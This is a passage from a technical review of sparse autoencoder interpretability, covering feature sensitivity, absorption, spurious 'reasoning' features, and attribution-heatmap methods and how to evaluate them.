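*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, by Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu, also tests features without using descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini reads fifteen passages that activate a feature and writes ten new ones with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt, the features fired less often on the new passages, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

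The study tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, the usual measure, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the text resembling their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

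To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written suitable text, people compared a feature's real examples with one further passage, without knowing where that passage came from. They judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature to be "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The samples were small (62 and 24 passages), but the new text seems to have been suitable. The features weren't necessarily faulty, since a feature might respond consistently to some distinction that people don't notice, which would make its examples look broader than it is. Even in that case, a label that people wrote or approved would be about as unreliable.

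The researchers also found that larger SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features fire.

These averages leave out most of the features in the larger SAEs. To enter the test, a feature had to fire at least fifteen times in two million tokens and keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after the researchers shortened them to about twenty tokens. Without the second condition, a feature that needs a long context would seem insensitive only because the test passages were short. But the filter excluded 51% of features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The published figures therefore describe fairly common features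 that need little context, and the sensitivity of the others remains unknown.

### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty is one cause of low sensitivity. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. All algebra is mathematics, so we would expect both to fire on algebra. But the SAE can lower its penalty by having only the algebra feature fire, with a decoder direction that covers both concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

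For example, let m and a be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the model's activity is m on most mathematical text and m + a on algebra. The straightforward SAE has one feature for m and one for a. On algebra, both features have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ.

In the alternative SAE, the algebra feature's decoder direction is (m + a)/√2, which also has length one. Its encoder direction is √2·a, so it has an activation of √2 on algebra and doesn't fire on other mathematics. The mathematics feature's encoder direction is m − a, so its activation is 1 on other mathematics and 1 − 1 = 0 on algebra. Both SAEs reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the second one's penalty on algebra is only about 1.41λ.

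*A is for Absorption* contains a more general proof, with a parameter δ that runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. Reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, and the sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the narrower concept sometimes occurs. Training therefore pushes towards absorption whenever one concept is a special case of another. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it has a similar incentive because absorption frees one of its k places for another feature.

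The mathematics feature's top examples would all be mathematical, so someone reading them would see nothing wrong. The algebra feature still carries the missing information, but a monitor that uses only the mathematics feature would miss every algebra problem, and its builder would need to know which narrower features to add. Absorption may also explain some of the decline in sensitivity with size, since a larger SAE has room for more narrow features.

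### Features that drop out under paraphrase

A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features active, so rewording a text can also push a feature out of the top k. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked which features remained active in SAEs for GPT-2 small. They focused especially on "rare" features, which they define as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

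In the largest SAE, rare features remained active after a paraphrase in 58% of cases, compared with 96% for the most common features. Whether a feature remained active depended heavily on how far above the cutoff it started. Among the instances closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out, while 0.6% of those furthest above it did. In one pair of sentences about the band BIGBANG, the paraphrase moved a feature from 128th, the last rank that counted as active, to 155th.

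To separate the effects of k and the number of features, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three values of k and three feature counts. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by almost 15 percentage points on average, while changing the number of features made a difference of about 2 points. As k grows, the values near the cutoff get closer together, and small changes in wording can reorder them.

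This is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' results. They found that size does matter, and that at a given size, SAEs with more active features were *more* sensitive. The two studies measured different things. Huang, Jiang and colleagues concentrated on rare features and on paraphrases, whereas Tian and colleagues used new text about the same kind of subject and averaged over all the features that passed their filter. More seriously, Huang, Jiang and colleagues gave the SAE the model's activity averaged over all the tokens in a text. The SAE had learned from individual tokens, so its features might behave differently on an average, which may not resemble the activity at any one token. Until someone runs both tests on the same SAEs, it seems unwise to blame either size or k in general.

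A feature that represents a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word, so a feature that stops firing under paraphrase isn't always faulty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat sensitivity as a measure of reliability, not as proof that a concept is missing.

They also tried to raise sensitivity by adding a training penalty whenever a feature that was active on a text failed to stay clearly above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.47 to 0.56, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The gain was only 1.7 points in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and there was none in Gemma 2 9B.

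### Do "reasoning" features respond to reasoning?

The tests so far assume that a feature's examples indicate what it should respond to. The examples may mislead when the label is abstract, such as "reasoning", because text about reasoning tends to contain the same few phrases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined a common method for finding reasoning features, which compares activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text and selects the features with the largest difference. This method could easily select a feature that fires on the word "wait", because step-by-step solutions often contain that word.

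They did this in 22 configurations, covering several models, layers and sets of reasoning text, and took the top 100 features in each. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into 64-token pieces of ordinary web text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the configuration.

Those percentages include some small effects. Ma and colleagues counted any statistically significant rise in average activation of at least 0.2 standard deviations. They also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and used whichever worked best for each feature. Even so, many supposed reasoning features responded strongly to a few words in the wrong place. In the main results, between 23% and 66% of features showed a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally called large.

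Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples to the features that this test did not rule out. From a feature's top tokens and examples, the model guessed what the feature detects, then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the top examples, keeping the reasoning and changing the words. A text without reasoning was a counterexample if it produced more than half the feature's highest activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase was one if it produced less than 5% of that activation. They ran this search on 248 features, for up to ten rounds each, and none met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

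They also suggest why SAEs might be biased toward such cues. Suppose reasoning text adds a fixed direction for the word "wait", with a strength of 10. It also adds a component that varies with the argument. This component has a total length of about 10 but is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, so its size along each is typically about 1. If λ is 6, the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity reduces every entry by 3 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 7, but only about 3 in 1,000 of the other entries remain nonzero. This model is deliberately simple, and real reasoning may not spread out so evenly, but it shows how an SAE could capture the vocabulary of reasoning without the rest.

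### Is the definition too strict?

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, doesn't respond to phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and remains stable when a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the logic. They describe this standard as intentionally strict. It seems a fair test of the claim that a feature represents reasoning itself, since that claim implies that wording shouldn't matter much. "Reasoning" is the wrong label for a feature that responds to "We are given", even though the feature may be interpretable.

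The search for counterexamples is a stricter test than the definition requires. A few counterexamples don't show how often a feature is wrong on ordinary text, and a feature could be right 95% of the time and still fail. It would help to know how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would pass ten rounds of testing by Gemini 3 Pro. If most of them failed too, the score of zero out of 248 would reflect the difficulty of the test more than anything about reasoning.

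"Reasoning" is also a broad category. A feature that fired only on steps that check an earlier result would be useful and arguably about reasoning, but it would be inactive on most reasoning text. The models in these experiments were also given short excerpts from existing solutions, and processing those may not involve the same computation as solving a problem. A better test of whether a feature is involved in a model's reasoning would record the feature's activation while the model solves a problem.

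Even so, a difference in average activation between two kinds of text is weak evidence for an abstract label when a handful of words can produce much of the same difference. Ma and colleagues, who examined this method, limit their conclusion to single features chosen with it, and leave open the possibility that information about reasoning is spread over many features.

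## How is an attribution heatmap for a feature made?

An attribution heatmap scores how much each part of an input contributes to a feature's activation. The researcher does not have to choose which words to test, as they would when inserting a word such as "wait" into ordinary text to see whether it activates the feature.

People often confuse attribution heatmaps with activation maps, which show where a feature is active. The white-to-orange shading in Templeton and colleagues' lists of examples is an activation map, and so is colour laid over the patches of a photograph where a feature is active. The SAE outputs activations directly, so an activation map needs only one run of the model and no estimation. An attribution heatmap is an estimate, and two methods can give quite different heatmaps for the same feature and input.

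### Why a feature can fire away from its evidence

Attribution heatmaps are needed mainly because attention moves information between tokens, so a feature can respond to tokens other than the one it fires on. At each token, an attention component computes a set of weights over the tokens and adds a weighted sum of information from them to the residual stream. After several layers, the vector at a token can contain a lot of information from other tokens. For example, a feature for chess might fire on the full stop that ends a sentence about a bishop and a rook, and its activation map would then highlight the full stop.

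The same thing happens in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them like tokens. Most also have a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image and doesn't correspond to any patch. A feature that fires on the class token has no location, so an activation map cannot show what in the image activated it.

Even a patch's own vector may have little to do with what is in the patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of patches in the vision model DINOv2 had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, mostly in uniform background areas. A simple classifier could read an ordinary patch's position from its vector 42% of the time, but only 23% of the time for these outliers. Recognising an aircraft from a single patch's vector worked 79% of the time with outliers and 17%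 with ordinary patches. The model seems to discard information about what is in the outlier patches and use their vectors to store information about the whole image. A feature for a type of aircraft could therefore fire on a patch of empty sky.

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traced how the information gets there, using 100 photographs and a smaller version of DINOv2. The affected background patches first attend unusually strongly to the class token, which receives 40% of their attention at layer 15. Their vectors start to lengthen sharply around layer 17, and the class token begins attending heavily to them a little later. When the researchers stopped all patches from attending to the class token, the affected vectors became 76% shorter on average, so this attention contributes substantially to the problem but doesn't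 account for all of the extra length. They report broadly similar trends in OpenCLIP-L/14, which is from the same family as the model used in the main study of heatmaps for SAE features.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A heatmap shows how much each part of the input contributes to one number, which the researcher must choose first. A feature has a separate activation at every token, and researchers usually choose the highest one in the input. If the feature is inactive, its ReLU is flat and every gradient is zero, so explaining why it is inactive requires using the value before the ReLU. Below, z is the chosen number and x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers that make up the input. In an image, these are pixel values. In text, they are usually the entries of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The score of a patch or token is normally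 the sum of the scores of its numbers.

The gradient, ∂z/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which z changes when xᵢ changes very slightly. Multiplying it by xᵢ gives a score called gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ. If z is a weighted sum of the inputs, this score is exactly what each input adds to z.

Because neural networks aren't linear, a gradient can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x an attribution of zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

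Their alternative, integrated gradients, requires a reference input x′, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a score of 1, equal to the whole rise in f.

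The scores always add up to z(x) − z(x′), the difference between the activation on the input and the activation on the reference. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference.

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but how that total is divided among the pixels depends on the reference. With a black reference image, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero no matter how the model uses it. The heatmap for a feature that responds to black cats could therefore leave out the cat's fur.

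### Occlusion and relevance propagation

Occlusion removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much z falls. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) writes this as f(x) − f(x without i) and calls it leave-one-out. Occlusion is easy to understand, but it takes one run for every part. Removing a patch also means putting something else there, so occlusion needs a replacement value, just as integrated gradients needs a reference.

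Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass through the network. It starts by giving the feature a relevance equal to its activation, then divides that relevance among the units one layer earlier, and so on back to the input. Suppose unit j computes the sum sⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ and has relevance Rⱼ. The basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it added:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / sⱼ) · Rⱼ

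A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The total relevance, including the share that goes to the biases, stays the same from layer to layer.

The basic rule doesn't cover attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The attention weight determines how much a token receives from another token, and the value is the information it receives. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) assigns half the relevance of each product to the weight and half to the value. The weight's half is then passed back through the softmax, the function that produces the weights, to the vectors the weights were computed from. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the values, so its heatmap shows where the information came from but not what determined the weights.

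If attribution for a product is split equally between its two factors, the result can depend on the order of multiplication. An example from You and colleagues is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The two networks always give the same output, and occlusion gives every input 24 in both. Integrated gradients cannot have this problem because it depends only on the function being computed. The softmax makes ordinary attention harder to regroup, so it is less clear how much the problem affects real transformers.

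### A feature that needs two things

Suppose a feature computes z = max(0, A + B − 1), where A and B are each 1 if some part of the image is present and 0 if it is absent. The feature fires only when both parts are present, and z is then 1.

The gradient there is 1 for both inputs, so gradient times input gives 1 for each. These add up to 2, although z is only 1. Occlusion also gives 1 for each, because removing either input lowers z from 1 to 0.

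With integrated gradients from the reference (0, 0), A and B rise together, and z stays at 0 until both reach one half. The gradient is therefore 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so each input gets 0.5. From the reference (1, 0), A never changes, so it gets 0, and z rises steadily with B, which gets 1. LRP gives A and B 1 each and the bias −1. Achtibat and colleagues mention that the bias's share can be divided equally among the inputs, which would leave A and B with 0.5 each.

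| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, bias keeps its share | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP, inputs divide the bias's share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All of these results are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures how much activation would disappear without one part. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) takes the rise in activation from an input with neither part to an input with both, and divides it between the parts. Integrated gradients from (1, 0) measures how much B added to an input that already contained A. The importance of A could therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which of these is measured.

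A reader also can't tell from the scores that the feature needs both parts. The next table compares this rule with two others that also give z = 1 when both parts are present. Under "either", one part is enough for full activation, and under "average", each part adds half.

| Rule | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: max(0, A + B − 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
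| Either: min(1, A + B) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average: (A + B)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives identical scores for all three. Occlusion distinguishes them if the reader has the raw scores and knows that z = 1. But most heatmaps scale their colours to the largest score, which makes "both" and "average" look the same.

With more parts, even the raw numbers don't show which parts work together, because each part gets only one score. Suppose four parts are all present, and compare z = AB + CD with z = AC + BD. Every method above gives A, B, C and D equal scores under both rules, although the parts work in different pairs. Sundararajan and colleagues note in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic that the network uses. Testing whether the feature needs both A and B means running the model with A alone, B alone,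 both and neither.

A heatmap may also not show which property of a region matters. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two image features that fire on nearly the same regions of the same images, although one seems to track whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. The paper is about activation maps, but two attribution heatmaps could just as easily highlight the same pattern. To tell the features apart, the researchers changed each feature's activation and decoded the result back into an image.

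### The "despair" feature

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, applied attribution directly to SAE features. They trained an SAE on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. For a given feature and image, they took the token where the feature's activation was highest and traced that activation back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the image patches, mainly with AttnLRP.

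Many features behaved as expected, such as one for human faces that fires on faces. But in the main example for a layer 22 feature named "despair", the most active patch was background floor, while the heatmap highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Someone labelling the feature from its most active patches would have seen pieces of floor.

To test the heatmaps, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches from the original, highest score first, while recording how quickly the feature's activation returned. They compared this with adding the patches on which the feature was most active. At layers 9, 16 and 22, the attribution scores recovered the activation faster, and AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods they tried. There was a modest improvement even for features that fire where their evidence is. (Images made of a few patches on a blank background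 are unlike anything the model trained on, which is a general weakness of insertion tests.)

This is good evidence that the highlighted patches are better at activating the feature than the patches it fires on, but it doesn't show that the patches it fires on are irrelevant. In the workshop version, Han and colleagues say they also tried removing patches, but left out the results because the activation dropped to zero immediately with every method, including the activation ranking. Perhaps the feature needs those patches as well, or perhaps blanking out almost anything disturbs it. Either way, the test couldn't separate good heatmaps from bad ones.

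To estimate how common such features are, the researchers looked through the first 100 features at each of several layers and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the heatmap. At layer 22, about 14% were non-local in this sense, including features they named "three" and "knight in armour". Non-local features were rare in the early layers, and below layer 9 the only ones were features of the class token.

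The general trend is plausible, since each layer of attention gives the model another chance to move information around. The 14% is much less certain. Even if the first 100 features were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 9% to 22%. They may not be representative, because the study used Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together, and some versions of that design put the broadest features first. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that classifying a feature as non-local was a matter of judgement. The count relies on comparing activation maps with heatmaps, so a feature with a wrong heatmap would count as non-local too.

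"Causal" in the paper's title is also a strong word for what the heatmaps provide. An attribution score estimates a part's contribution, and the insertion test gives some causal evidence by changing the input to check those estimates. But the paper also claims that some features need a combination of parts, like the rule "both" above. It describes "despair" as firing only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, and a "roaring face" feature as needing eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. A heatmap cannot establish these claims. The obvious test for "despair" would be to show the model the pills without the face and the face without the pills.

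The same researchers seem to have become more cautious in a longer follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They renamed the method from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation". They now write of "attributional evidence", call the insertion test a proxy and say that their method "generally outperforms" the activation ranking, where the first paper said "highly outperformed".

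The "three" feature in the follow-up is a good example of what heatmaps can add. It fires in seemingly arbitrary places, and its most active patches have no obvious theme, so its label would be hard to guess from the activation maps. Its heatmaps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Heatmaps also work for class-token features, one of which draws on green areas from all over the image.

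The way the researchers combine scores in the follow-up makes the heatmaps harder to read. AttnLRP gives each patch one score for each number in its vector, and the researchers reduce these to a single score by taking the length of the vector of scores. Because a length is never negative, a patch that suppresses the feature can look exactly like one that activates it. The combined scores also no longer add up to the activation.

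### Attribution in language models

Han and colleagues left language models for future work, but the methods carry over with few changes. Achtibat and colleagues had already interpreted neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model, by collecting the passages that activated a neuron most and then using AttnLRP to find the tokens responsible. The top passages for one neuron, taken from Wikipedia summaries, included sentences about winter temperatures and January being the coldest month, and the heatmaps highlighted the relevant words. The documentation of their software library, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, suggests using the same method to label SAE features in language models.

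Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, used SAE features in a language model fine-tuned to detect Alzheimer's disease from clinical data. They first score how important each feature is to the model's diagnosis, which is attribution from features to the output, and then carry those scores back to the input. If feature i has activation aᵢ and importance ψᵢ, the score of input number k is

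Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂xₖ

The sum mixes all the features, so it gives a heatmap for the diagnosis. Setting ψ to 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest would give a heatmap for that feature, but the formula would then be the plain gradient, which has the weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out.

A researcher can also trace a feature's activation to earlier components of the model rather than directly to the input. For an SAE on the residual stream, the first step is exact, because the residual stream is the sum of those components' outputs and the encoder takes a weighted sum of its entries. Each component's contribution can therefore be calculated separately. A chess feature's activation of 6 might consist of 1 from the embedding, 4 from an attention component in layer 3, 2 from an MLP and −1 from the bias.

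The attention component's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so the researcher can divide the 4 further and might find that 3.5 of it came from the word "bishop". This step takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the component attended to "bishop". By layer 3, the vector at "bishop" may also contain information from other words, which the researcher would then have to trace too. MLPs are harder because they aren't linear. Researchers usually replace the MLP with its gradient on this input, which is accurate only for small changes, and the errors can build up when the route passes through several MLPs.

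Liu and Deng use the first of these contributions without running any text. They multiply a feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to list the tokens that tend to activate the feature directly. This works for any input but covers only the token's own contribution, so a feature that depends mostly on context would need the other steps.

Attribution graphs connect the SAE features of one layer to those of the next. Each connection is a derivative that predicts how much a later feature's score would change if an earlier feature's activation changed. Similarly, in vision models, Gu and colleagues use gradients to trace class-token features back to patch features in the previous layer, and Kim and colleagues link concepts across layers with integrated gradients.

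For TopK SAEs, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) explains that the graph assumes the same k features stay active after the change, so these derivatives miss the effect of features entering or leaving the top k. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that entered or left the top k accounted for most of the total change in activations.

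Li corrected this by adding the predicted change to every feature's score and then choosing the top k again. In one pair of SAEs, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. (However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's output changed on a grammar task.) The problem was much smaller in a ReLU SAE, where a feature's activation falls gradually to zero instead of jumping from the cutoff to zero.

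A gradient-based heatmap for a TopK feature can also understate the effect of a word that keeps the feature active. Suppose a feature's score is 5.0, the strongest feature outside the top k has a score of 4.9, and one word contributes 0.2 to the first score and nothing to the second. Without that word, the feature's score would be 4.8, so it would drop out of the top k and its activation would fall from 5.0 to zero. Gradient times input would give the word an attribution of 0.2, while occlusion would give it 5.0.

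## How can one test whether a heatmap is right?

Researchers usually can't check a heatmap against a known answer, because they don't already know which words or patches activate the feature. They can instead test, for example, whether the heatmap changes when the model changes, and whether removing the parts it highlights lowers the activation, as both should happen if the heatmap is right. Researchers designed most of these tests for heatmaps that explain an image classifier's output, and not all of them apply to the activation of a single feature.

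### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some heatmaps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using a neural network. The outlines of a bird lie on the bird, so they could easily be mistaken for an explanation of why a classifier recognised it.

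"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and recomputes the heatmap at each stage. It also shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a second network to memorise the wrong labels, and compares that network's heatmaps with the original's. If a method gives the same heatmap despite these changes, the heatmap can't show anything that the network learned.

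Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed as the weights were randomized. The plain gradient passed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird remained visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Ranking the pixels by the absolute value of their scores gave similar results before and after randomization, but when the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

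These results depend partly on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits contains only the digit, so a good method might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one object determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random ones. The evidence is mostly a few example heatmaps, but it is enough to show that the earlier failure wasn't due only to the method.

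The results also depend on how one measures similarity. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined a common measure, the structural similarity index. They proved that two heatmaps have the lowest expected similarity when their pixels are uncorrelated, unless the heatmaps tend to be opposites. A method that produced random dots would therefore do extremely well on the randomization test. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may have helped gradient heatmaps pass.

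Binder and colleagues also object that part of a heatmap should survive when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of lake, no heatmap should highlight the lake, whatever the upper layers do. Networks with skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, may also give similar outputs after a layer is randomized. A transformer's residual stream has the same effect, so this objection probably applies to the models that researchers study with SAEs. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image instead of randomizing the network, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient-based methods that had done better under randomization.

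Randomization is still useful for rejecting a method that ignores the model, but passing is only weak evidence that a method highlights the right parts. A similar check for SAE features would compare the heatmaps for two features on the same photograph. If the heatmaps for a dog feature and a grass feature both highlight the dog, they are probably showing what stands out in the photograph.

### Removing the highlighted parts

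A deletion test ranks the parts of an input by their heatmap scores, blanks them out from the highest down and records the output after each step. The heatmap is better if the output falls faster. An insertion test adds the parts to a blank input instead, as Han and colleagues did with their heatmaps for SAE features. Either test should detect a heatmap that highlights parts that don't affect the output.

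A photograph full of blank squares is unlike anything the model saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, yet new classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it. A heatmap could therefore do well on a deletion test because blanking the highlighted pixels disrupts the network, even if those pixels contain little evidence.

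Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image and then trains new networks from scratch. If the heatmap is good, this should lower accuracy more than blanking random pixels does. In a toy problem with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, they removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative inputs began to be removed. On real photographs, heatmaps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal.

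Retraining is also flawed, because it can give a perfect heatmap a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple task in which a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect heatmap highlights the object, and blanking it leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can learn to use the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the heatmap is scored as if it had missed the object.

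Rong and colleagues instead fill in the removed pixels so that the removal is hard to detect. They found that retraining then made little difference, and skipping it reduced computation by up to 99%. Their test, ROAD, is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a heatmap changes its score under both ROAR and ROAD, although blurring adds no information about the model.

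Retraining is hardly an option for SAE features, because a new model would have different internal activity and might not contain the feature under study. It helps if the original model already tolerates missing parts of an image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that a small vision transformer kept its prediction when large parts of an image were missing, while a convolutional network changed its prediction much sooner. But removing parts of an image may change a single feature's activation even when the prediction stays the same. When Han and colleagues removed patches from photographs, their features' activations dropped to zero at once.

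Text with missing words is unusual too. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) still used deletion tests to compare token heatmaps for Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model's training covered the altered states those interventions produce. By that standard, even a good result in a deletion test on an ordinary model may be weak evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

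### An impossibility theorem

People often use a heatmap to guess what would happen if the input were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some of the most popular methods, such guesses are not guaranteed to be better than chance.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the reference (or from the average output, if there are several references). Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each part of the input, then each part's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages how much a part adds to the output over all the orders in which the parts could be added. The model must come from a class that includes simple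 functions made of straight segments, as ReLU networks do. The reference, or at least some of the references, must lie outside the range of small changes in question.

Suppose a feature's activation depends only on the brightness x of one patch. The reference has x = 0 and the actual image has x = 1. Compare two possible rules for the activation:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 6 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both f and g are 0 at the reference and 1 on the image, so any complete method gives the patch a score of 1 under either rule. But g rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 1. Making the patch slightly brighter therefore raises the activation under f and lowers it under g, even though the heatmap is the same for both.

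The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour close to the image, one can change the function farther away so that the score takes any chosen value. If someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with x, their guaranteed rate of correct detections can't exceed their worst-case rate of false alarms, so in the worst case they do no better than a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result, like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about extreme activations, and trained networks may not contain such awkward bends. Bilodeau and colleagues respond by considering functions of the form axⁿ − x, which are too simple for the main theorem to cover. With a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable set of references, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between a quarter and a half of the time.

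They also tested trained networks on eight datasets. One task was to predict from a heatmap whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and another was to identify the inputs to which the output was unusually sensitive. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because those networks were simpler. On images, every method was close to chance. The image tests were harsh, however, because they were about individual pixels, and few people would read a heatmap that closely.

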